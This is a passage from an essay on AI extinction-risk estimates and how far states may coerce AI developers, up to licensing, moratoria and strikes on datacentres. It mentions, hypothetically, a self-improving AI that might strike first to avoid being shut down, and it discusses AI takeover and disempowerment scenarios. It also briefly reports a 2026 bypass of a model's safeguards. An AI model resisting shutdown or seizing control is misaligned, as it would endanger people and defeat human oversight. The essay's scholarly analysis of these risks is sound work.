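Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still uses similar figures. *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024) gives its target for a person living off the site as a yearly risk of death from accidents of at most 1 in 10,000, and ideally 1 in a million. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. These are targets for inspectors, not legal limits, though ONR expects any new facility to meet at least the weaker ones. Aviation rules measure risk per hour of flight, and the usual benchmark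 for certifying a large airliner is about one in a billion for each kind of failure that would destroy the aircraft.

On Hubinger's estimate, the risk from AI is about a hundred times the British limit for the public. Even if his estimate were a hundred times too high, and the risk were 0.1 percent over the decade, it would still be the most that HSE tolerates from a chemical works. Most people who dismiss a 10 percent estimate as alarmist have not said that the risk is below 0.1 percent.

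The limits may not carry over to AI. Nuclear engineers can build up an estimate from the failure rates of pumps and valves, although they can't say exactly how often staff will misunderstand what a reactor is doing. Nobody has anything comparable for superintelligence. But nuclear regulators require the operator to make the case that a plant is safe before it can run, and Häggström wants the same for AI developers. Under such a rule, a company that can't estimate the risk of its product would not be allowed to release it.

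The benefits are a more serious difference. A nuclear power station produces electricity, which other plants could supply. Suppose advanced AI would halve the ordinary risk of dying. By HSE's figures, a British man of 40 at the time had about a 1 in 600 chance of dying within a year, so AI would cut his risk by 1 in 1,200 a year. That is eight times the limit for the public, and if he thinks only of himself he might reasonably accept a risk well above that limit, but the cut is still far smaller than the 1 in 95 risk he would be taking on. A man of 60 had a 1 in 65 chance of dying within the year, so his risk would fall by 1 in 130, which is close to 1 in 95. Even if AI does everything its supporters hope, the old therefore have much more reason than the young to accept the risk, and nobody can consent on behalf of both.

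It would also be a mistake to set a target for extinction by scaling down the targets for large accidents in proportion to the number of deaths. A target of 1 in 100,000 for a hundred deaths would become about 1 in 8 trillion for 8.2 billion deaths. No developer of any technology could demonstrate a risk that low, and the rule would have the same problem with tiny probabilities as the expected-harm rule.

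Britain's method for setting its limits probably carries over to AI better than the numbers do. HSE held that the people who bear a risk should make the final judgement about it through public discussion and representative institutions, with expert advice. It also found that people want involuntary risks to be much lower than the ones they choose. However, the limits mainly affect whether an operator gets a licence. A power station that misses its target may have to close, but nobody treats the missed target as grounds for a military attack.

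### Developers, employees, suppliers and users

Some people who build advanced AI believe they are making extinction less likely, because they expect someone to build it anyway and think it should be someone careful. They may be blameless if they sincerely believe this, but it can still be permissible to stop them if they are wrong, just as it can be permissible to take the keys from a drunk driver who believes he is sober.

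The case is harder if the developer is right. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 percent with a certain careful company in the race and would be 12 percent without it. Stopping that company alone would then raise everyone's risk. Now suppose ten companies can each truthfully say this, given that the other nine carry on. Together they still create the 10 percent risk. This defence can therefore protect a careful company from being singled out, but it gives the industry little protection against a rule that stops all ten, because the danger each company claims to reduce comes from the others.

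This also helps make sense of a seemingly backwards result of the probability cut-off rule, that a ban on ten companies is easier to justify than a ban on one. The result makes sense if each company's excuse for continuing is that the other nine won't stop.

A junior engineer at one of these companies adds very little to the risk, and someone else would take her job if she left. Her liability should be small, but it seems too generous to say she has none, since thousands of people in her position make up the workforce. A state may make her stop the work even if she loses her job, because she has no right to keep a job that endangers other people. Sending her to prison requires much more. At a minimum, the law must be clear and she must first have a fair chance to leave.

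The most detailed plan for coercing people like her is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that each country impose penalties strong enough to deter banned research. They say the penalties may need to be severe, and cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They also suggest that governments consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where they work, including people who have only worked in neighbouring fields.

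People in neighbouring fields have not created the risk. Questioning them is more like calling a witness than stopping a drunk driver. Courts do compel witnesses to testify, but that is no reason to coerce these people beyond questioning them. The number of people affected also grows quickly as coercion extends beyond the leading AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that these companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. They also mention an alternative that requires no liability. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work so that they would be less tempted to sell what they knew.

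A chip maker is further from the danger, since most uses of its chips are harmless. Governments already make sellers of explosives keep records and refuse some customers, without accusing the sellers of anything, and they could do the same for chips. The draft treaty would require 14 days' notice and official approval before anyone moved AI chips.

Taking the chips from their owners is a bigger step. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could do this under its constitutional power to take private property for public use, provided that it pays the owners. Compensation makes sense if the owners are not liable for the risk. A town that needs a farmer's field for a flood barrier has to pay for the field. Police who stop a drunk driver don't have to pay for his trip home, because he created the danger. A company that bought its chips for a training run it knew to be dangerous would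 likewise have a weaker claim to compensation.

Ordinary computer users have done nothing to create the risk. The draft treaty would exempt any set of chips no more powerful than sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. But this limit might not last. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the limit would have to shrink at the same rate, from sixteen chips to one in about two and a half years, and eventually home computers would exceed it.

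Scher and colleagues think that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable and doubt that it is even possible, which is one reason they want to restrict research as well as chips. If research stops, the algorithms stop improving and the limit can stay where it is. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But the defensive argument favours coercing several thousand researchers whose work adds to the danger over monitoring billions of people whose computers don't.

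### Coercing people who are not liable

A state that coerces a bystander needs a lesser-evil justification, meaning that the harm to the bystander has to prevent a much greater harm to others. When someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one person on a side track, the person on the side track has done nothing to lose their protection against being harmed. If diverting the trolley is permissible, it is because five deaths are so much worse than one.

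The two kinds of justification have different consequences for the person coerced. A drunk driver has no right to fight off a police officer who reaches for his keys. The person on the side track may surely jam the switch, and if they are killed, their family has a claim to compensation. Similarly, a company that resists a justified licensing rule does wrong, but people who encrypt their hard drives to avoid a blanket search may be doing nothing wrong, even if the search is justified.

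Lazar's distinction between justifying an act and requiring it also applies here. He and Peter Graham argue that an act permissible only as the lesser evil is often permissible but not required, so someone who can't bring herself to divert the trolley has not necessarily done anything wrong.

People tend to argue directly from a high estimate of extinction risk to what governments must do. Scher and colleagues, for example, write that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate global enforcement. If a government may coerce developers, it plausibly must, because protecting people from those who endanger them is a basic duty of the state and coercing developers violates no bystander's rights. But on Lazar and Graham's view, measures that harm bystanders can be permitted without being required, so a government that fully accepted the 10 percent estimate might be free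 either to monitor every computer in the country or to refuse.

One could object that a government, unlike a passer-by at the switch, has the job of protecting the public. This objection has some force when the measure applies to the government's own citizens, who have given it that job and can vote it out, but less when the bystanders live abroad.

Many measures affect both liable people and bystanders. A ban on advanced AI would harm a patient who might have lived if AI had found a cure in time. That loss counts heavily against the ban in judging whether it does more good than harm. But the ban doesn't use force against the patient, and nobody has a right to a benefit that others could produce only by wrongly endangering everyone, just as a passenger has no right to a ride from a drunk driver whom the police have stopped.

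### From licensing to force against other states

Who is coerced therefore matters as much as how harsh the measure is. The ranking below starts with the state measures that are easiest to justify.

| Measure | Who bears it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Companies that choose to build advanced AI | The ordinary standard for dangerous products |
| Moratorium | The same companies and their researchers | A risk that no licence condition can make tolerable |
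| Compulsory inspection | Also people who turn out to have done nothing | Credible evidence about a particular site |
| Surveillance of everyone's computing | Everyone | A lesser-evil justification |
| Force against a state outside a treaty | Staff, neighbours and, if it leads to war, a large part of the world | A lesser-evil justification with a very high threshold |

Licensing only requires a company to show that its product is safe enough before selling it. On June 12, 2026, the US government did something similar after the products were on sale, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company had switched both models off to comply. According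 to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that was the only way to be sure of complying, and it meant cutting off every customer.

The government was worried about national security, and no estimate of extinction risk is known to have played a part. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find security flaws in software. It replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

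A state can evidently stop the release of an AI model without claiming that billions of lives depend on it, though it is doubtful that it did so properly in this case. Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, and complained that the letter gave no details of the concern. That complaint matters to the defensive argument, because a company can't show that it poses no threat if nobody tells it what the threat is. The order also singled out foreign employees, who were no more responsible for the danger than their American colleagues.

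**A moratorium** may need only a little more justification than licensing, though it looks much harsher. A licensing law that requires developers to show that their AI meets some safety standard becomes a moratorium if none of them can. Scher and colleagues think this is the case with superintelligence, since nobody knows how to align it. Their proposed treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for runs above 10²², with exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. Its ban on research needs a stronger case than its ban on training, because it restricts what people may investigate and publish as well as what they may build.

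**Compulsory inspection** burdens a company much less than a moratorium does, but it ranks higher because it reaches people who may be innocent. Under the draft treaty, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a demand, and officials could search anyone leaving it in the meantime. The safeguards are fairly strong. A demand would require credible information and the agreement of both the United States and China, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. With limits like these, inspection resembles a search warrant, which also requires evidence about a particular place but doesn't require a catastrophe to justify it.

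**Surveillance of everyone's computing** applies even to people whom nobody suspects of anything. It is the first measure on the list for which the size of the extinction estimate really matters. A government would have to show that the danger was great enough to override everyone's privacy, and that it couldn't get most of the protection by watching only large datacentres.

**Force against a state outside a treaty** is the hardest form of coercion to justify. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for Time, Yudkowsky favours airstrikes on datacentres, including those in countries outside the agreement, and a ban that would bind even governments and militaries. The draft treaty puts this in legal terms, invoking the right of self-defence to let signatories sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities in any country, including one that had never signed. They would normally have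 to try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, explain publicly what they were attacking and why, and stop once the threat was gone.

Coercing a country that never signed the draft treaty isn't necessarily wrong. Police can take a drunk driver's keys without his consent, and a country that really was building superintelligence would endanger everybody. But the draft infers this from too little evidence, since any unauthorised training above a fixed limit on computation would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from before 2025, took about three times the limit, so a country that merely repeated that training run would meet the treaty's definition. A fixed limit is reasonable when the penalty is a fine, as with speeding, but it is a poor ground for killing people. The draft's own requirement of proportionality ought to rule out a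 strike in such a case.

Even when the threat is real, an attack to stop it will probably kill people who aren't liable for the threat, such as cleaners and neighbours. The draft treaty tells attackers to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements." Scher and colleagues point to earlier attacks on weapons programmes, including the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But the fact that states have carried out these attacks doesn't show that the attacks were justified.

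The people most at risk from a strike on a datacentre might live far from it. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the war his policy could cause. The defensive argument can't answer this objection, because that argument applies to the attackers as well. Suppose a strike carried a 1 percent chance of starting a war that killed a tenth of humanity. On average, each person would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, ten times the annual risk that HSE would tolerate for the public from a large plant. Like the developers, the governments that ordered the strike would be imposing a risk on billions of people who had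 never agreed to it.

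## What the published estimates say

Hubinger's 10 percent is one researcher's opinion. Other published estimates of the risk from AI run from one in a million to 70 percent, a range that could support almost any conclusion about coercion. Much of the range comes from differences in what people were estimating. The lowest figure is for extinction by 2030, and the highest is for a world in which nobody regulates AI or agrees to slow it down.

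### The expert panel of 2026

The newest large set of estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* as a group of 339 experts, including people in industry and academia, who make precise forecasts about AI every month. The institute also questions members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

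In the ninth round, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The forecasters answered for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

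The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates of the risk under slow and rapid AI progress. With slow progress, the estimates are 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. With rapid progress, they are 1, 5 and 10 percent. The median is the middle answer, so about half the experts put the risk by 2100 at 10 percent or more in the rapid case. An overall forecast also depends on how likely rapid progress is. Someone who accepted both medians and thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the risk by 2100 at 6 percent.

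This 10 percent is much less alarming than Hubinger's because it covers the rest of the century instead of one decade, and it includes disasters that would leave seven billion people alive.

The forecasters also disagreed about which disasters to blame on AI. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow. Those who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. On that view, a nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning system would presumably count as an AI disaster. Others thought the main dangers besides AI were also large.

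Superforecasters gave a low probability of extinction, but they were more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. The institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70 percent, the median expert at 62 percent and the public at 35 percent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

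Both groups also considered coercion a real possibility. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The US order against Anthropic came two days after the survey closed, but it would not have counted because the models were already public.

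### Leaders in the field of existential risk

Attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in the study and prevention of existential risk, were much more worried. In February the organisers asked them for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine people gave 70 percent or more.

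The question did not mention AI. Many respondents regard AI as the main danger, but their answers could also cover the risk from a pandemic or a nuclear war, and one respondent thought most of the risk came from events such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

They also understood disempowerment differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans like today's remained. A third asked how much control most people have over their own time now. These differences make it hard to say exactly which outcome the 25 percent refers to.

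### Surveys of AI researchers

A widely quoted figure of 5 percent comes from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in autumn 2023. They invited about 20,000 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 took part. The survey contained several versions of the question about extinction. In one, which set no date, 1,321 people estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

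*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the researchers' answers with those of language models. The researchers' median was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

The median is below 10 percent and the mean is above it, because a minority gave very high figures, which raise the mean but not the median. Grace and colleagues also reported that 38 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. It would be equally misleading to say that AI researchers as a group accept Hubinger's figure or to treat everyone who does as a crank.

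About 14 percent of those invited took part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many were written from the viewpoint of people who already believe in AI doom. If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the 5 percent figure is too high. But researchers who find the topic upsetting may also have stayed away, and nobody knows which group was larger.

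A team at University College London avoided this problem by asking an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", without mentioning extinction. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 4,260 people responded to the survey, which took place in the summer of 2024. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team reported that the answers were very different from the familiar picture of computer scientists fixated on existential threats.

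The two surveys are compatible, because someone can think that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. The London survey shows that extinction isn't the first worry that comes to mind for most researchers, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

Other recent polls also lack a probability. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in November in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is direct evidence of what they want done, but not of how likely they think extinction is. One researcher might favour a slowdown because extinction seems likely, another because even a 1 percent chance seems too high, and a third because of jobs. The Express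 Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but "moderate" could mean 1 percent or 30 percent.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is older than the other surveys, but it is still the most careful attempt to get superforecasters and experts to answer the same question. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other sources. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI.

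The forecasters worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate forecasters, so for the long-range questions it paid people partly for predicting what the others would say. It also gave prizes for good written reasons.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the median estimates. Extinction here means that AI kills everyone or reduces the population below 5,000. The AI experts put the chance of this at 0.02 percent by 2030, 1.1 percent by 2050 and 3 percent by 2100. The superforecasters gave 0.0001, 0.03 and 0.38 percent for the same years. For a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, the experts gave 12 percent and the superforecasters 2.13 percent.

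The two groups were much closer on other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median estimates of the risk from all causes combined by 2100. Experts, this time from every field, gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction, while superforecasters gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The gap in percentage points was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war.

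The institute hoped that participants would persuade one another and offered them money for doing so, but few changed their minds. The format may be part of the reason. Participants who commented on the announcement described slow exchanges of written comments among mostly anonymous teammates. One got feedback so late that he had forgotten his own reasoning, and another had wanted to set up calls to look into the disagreements. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Months of this kind of argument did not bring the groups together, but that does not show that nothing could.

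### Individual estimates

People who publish their own estimates usually also choose the question they answer. Hadshar lists several such estimates from before the tournament. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120. By that he meant the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without anyone dying. At the low end, a researcher named Fodor put the chance of extinction by the same date at 0.0005 percent.

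Joseph Carlsmith, also a philosopher, estimated the risk in steps, each assuming the earlier ones had happened. He gave a 65 percent chance that by 2070 people could build and afford AI systems capable of planning and seeking power. He then gave an 80 percent chance that people would have strong incentives to use such systems, a 40 percent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and a 65 percent chance that some of the dangerous ones would seek power in ways that did enormous damage, such as more than a trillion dollars' worth. Multiplying the four gives about 14 percent. Including the chance that this damage would lead to an existential catastrophe lowered his estimate to 5 percent.

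More recent estimates tend to be higher and less exact. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from September. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

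*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", but he gave no number with that warning. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) wrote that complete disempowerment and extinction could be "more likely than not", either quickly or gradually, and called for an international ban on more powerful AI.

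People with striking views are more likely to make the news, so a list like this gives little idea of what a typical researcher thinks. The surveys and panels give a better idea, and the table below lists their main results.

| Source | Who answered | Outcome | By | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, May–June 2026 | Experts (339 on the panel in 2025) | AI causes the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2 percent if progress is slow, 10 percent if rapid |
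| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 leaders in the field | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Median 25 percent, mean 34 percent |
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5 percent, mean 16.2 percent |
| Persuasion tournament, June–October 2022 | 30 AI experts | AI causes the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 12 percent |
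| The same | 88 superforecasters | The same | 2100 | Median 2.13 percent |
| The same | 29 AI experts | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | Median 3 percent |
| The same | 88 superforecasters | The same | 2100 | Median 0.38 percent |

### Definitions, dates and conditions

An estimate can change several-fold depending on how the outcome is defined. In the tournament, the experts' estimate for catastrophe was four times their estimate for extinction, and for the superforecasters the ratio was between five and six. If the same ratios held for the 2026 panel, its 10 percent estimate for rapid progress would correspond to roughly 2 percent for extinction.

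Including disempowerment makes a similar difference. One AI safety researcher, discussing the summit's results, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. He mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of leading to literal extinction over the following 300 years. Multiplying the two gives about a 9 percent chance of extinction, so he could honestly report a "p(doom)" of 35 percent or 9 percent.

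In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne further distinguish loss of control from loss of autonomy within disempowerment. If AI systems held political power but left people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, humans would have lost control but not autonomy. They count a loss of autonomy, but not a mere loss of control, as a failure to survive. They also look ahead a few thousand years, so any estimate of theirs would be hard to compare with one for the next decade.

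The period an estimate covers matters just as much. A constant risk of 10 percent per decade would add up to about 54 percent by 2100, while a 10 percent risk by 2100 is only about 1.4 percent per decade. The risk probably won't be constant, since many people expect it to be concentrated in the years when AI first overtakes humans, but two people who both say "10 percent" may still disagree widely if they mean different periods.

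Some of the disagreement is about whether very advanced AI will arrive at all. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the AI experts' from 2 percent to 6 percent. The experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, although the gap in percentage points grew. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3 and 7 percent, so the experts' was little more than twice as high. These figures are rough, because only 23 AI experts answered and the follow-up question didn't specify what causes the extinction.

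The condition that matters most for coercion is whether governments act. A government considering a ban needs to know how likely disaster is without one, whereas an ordinary forecast already includes the chance that governments act in time. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel expected earlier disasters to lead to protective laws, so they doubted that a tenth of humanity would die. Cappelen and colleagues list a worldwide ban on dangerous AI research as one of the four main ways humanity might survive.

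Citing a low forecast as a reason not to regulate is therefore circular if the forecast is low because the forecaster expects regulation. Williams avoided this problem by stating the condition on his 70 percent, which makes it more useful than an unconditional estimate for deciding whether to regulate, even if it is not a good estimate.

### Who answers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) shows how much estimates can depend on who is surveyed. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for another 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of the about 180 people who came, 89 completed a survey both before and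 after the event.

The main question came from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer was between 40 and 60 percent before the talk and between 60 and 80 percent after the event, and the mean rose from about 50 percent to 57 percent. In the survey of AI researchers, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16 percent.

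The event raised the mean by only about 6 points, while the audience had started 34 points above the AI researchers. The added instruction probably explains some of this gap. Some may also come from the more than two years of progress between the surveys, or from the audience picking from ranges instead of writing a number. But much of it seems likely to come from who chooses to attend an event about a book with that title. Familiarity with the arguments doesn't explain the gap, since people who knew more about them did not start with noticeably higher estimates.

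The other samples have similar problems. The summit was for people who already work on existential risk, and few people choose that career if they think the risk is negligible. Critics complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing one outlook, and that attendees had read memos promoting some of its priorities. The organisers said this was a fair description of an event about existential risk, but thought the critics overstated how much this affected the answers.

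In the tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats reducing AI risk as a leading priority, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the two groups' estimates may therefore reflect their different levels of involvement in that movement.

Selection can also push estimates down. Kestin and Soares suggest that AI researchers may underestimate the dangers because of their choice of career. Someone who was sure that AI would kill everyone would be less likely to build it, and someone who does build it has reason to hope that it is safe. A panel chosen by its organisers, like the one in 2026, is less exposed to these effects than an open invitation, but the people invited can still decline.

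### What they still disagree about

Some of the disagreement remains after all these allowances. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 1 percent chance by 2030, and a 5 percent chance by 2050, that at least a tenth of humanity would die. This suggests about 2 percent by 2036. Over roughly the same ten years, Hubinger puts the chance that everyone dies at over 10 percent, which is at least five times as high for a much worse outcome.

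In the tournament, where everyone answered the same question for the same date, the experts' median probability of extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. But the forecasters most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to 45 shorter-range questions, according to a passage from the tournament's report that one commenter quoted. This suggests that forecasters disagree mostly about what would happen once AI is far more capable than it was in 2022.

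The written reasons that Hadshar summarises support this. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be hard, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Humans would also defend themselves, and AI could help them. The more worried forecasters answered that a self-improving AI could find means nobody has thought of, might strike first to avoid being shut down, and would have to succeed only once. Nobody can settle the disagreement by observing present systems, because both sides are describing something that doesn't exist yet.

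People also disagree about whether extinction or survival needs explaining. Someone who thinks of extinction as an extraordinary event will want a detailed account of how it could happen, and will find a weak point in any account. Cappelen and colleagues instead ask for a detailed account of how humanity survives. They describe four layers of protection, all of which must fail for disaster to occur: AI may hit a technical limit, humanity may ban the dangerous kinds, the systems may have goals that leave people alive, or people may be able to detect and disable the systems whose goals don't.

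Fairly ordinary differences in confidence can produce the whole range of estimates. Suppose that each of the four layers has the same chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If that chance is 20 percent, the risk of disaster is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. At 50 percent it is about 6 percent, and at 70 percent it is 24 percent. These results are close to the estimates of a superforecaster, an AI researcher and a summit attendee, respectively. People can differ this much about each layer without thinking one another unreasonable, even though their final estimates differ by a factor of 150.

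The remaining gap is large enough to matter for regulation. Spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent gives each person about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in an AI extinction each year, and the experts' 3 percent gives about 1 in 2,600. Britain's safety regulator would tolerate an annual risk to the public of at most 1 in 10,000 from a large industrial plant, which the experts' estimate exceeds and the superforecasters' does not. But the superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 gave 1 percent, or about 1 in 7,800 a year, which also exceeds the limit. Their overall estimate stayed below it because AGI might not arrive in time, and that was easier to believe in 2022 than after the leaps in autonomy and hacking ability that Axios described in September 2026.

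## Whether the estimates are reliable enough to justify coercion

A government that wanted to act on the tournament's numbers would have to choose between the experts' estimates and the superforecasters'. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think it should rely on neither. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the published estimates are guesses and that a government can't restrict people's freedom based on guesses. This undermines the third premise of the argument for coercion, though they don't claim that the risk is low.

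### Where a probability can come from

If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, people would ask how they knew before taking it seriously. They think a forecaster can answer only by pointing to similar past cases, a model of how the event would come about, or personal judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a *reference class*. No single class is correct, but for car accidents the choice of class might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. For human extinction through AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

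Even a large body of data may not make an estimate of extinction risk reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal starts from a record of over 13,000 terrorist attacks across fifty years, in which the death tolls follow a regular statistical pattern. Extending that pattern gives a chance of about 3 in a billion that an attack will kill everyone in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously, because the pattern would have to hold far beyond the largest attack on record, and a slight departure from it could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

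Scientists can model the risk from asteroids because asteroids are a purely physical system. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help scientists estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. The risk from AI, by contrast, depends on what researchers invent and what governments do about it. Some models estimate when human-level AI will arrive, usually by guessing how much computation a human brain performs, but they don't cover the loss of control.

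The probability of each step in Carlsmith's estimate is a judgement, though the step-by-step structure may make it look like a model too. titotal gives a cautionary example from 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50 percent chance of surviving each. That implied about a 2 percent chance of winning the nomination, which Trump then won. Silver probably went wrong by treating the stages as independent, when a candidate who has survived three of them is more likely to survive the rest. Carlsmith's method avoids this mistake, but it still requires judging how much the earlier steps should change the probabilities of the later ones.

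That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously. The middle half of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, and the middle half of its superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at the participants' written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI, with no quantitative models behind it.

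### Why a track record is not enough

People often trust a judgement without understanding the reasons for it, because the person making it has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think past accuracy justifies trusting someone's forecast of extinction. Someone who is good at predicting elections may not be good at predicting something so different, and nobody could be rewarded for correctly forecasting extinction.

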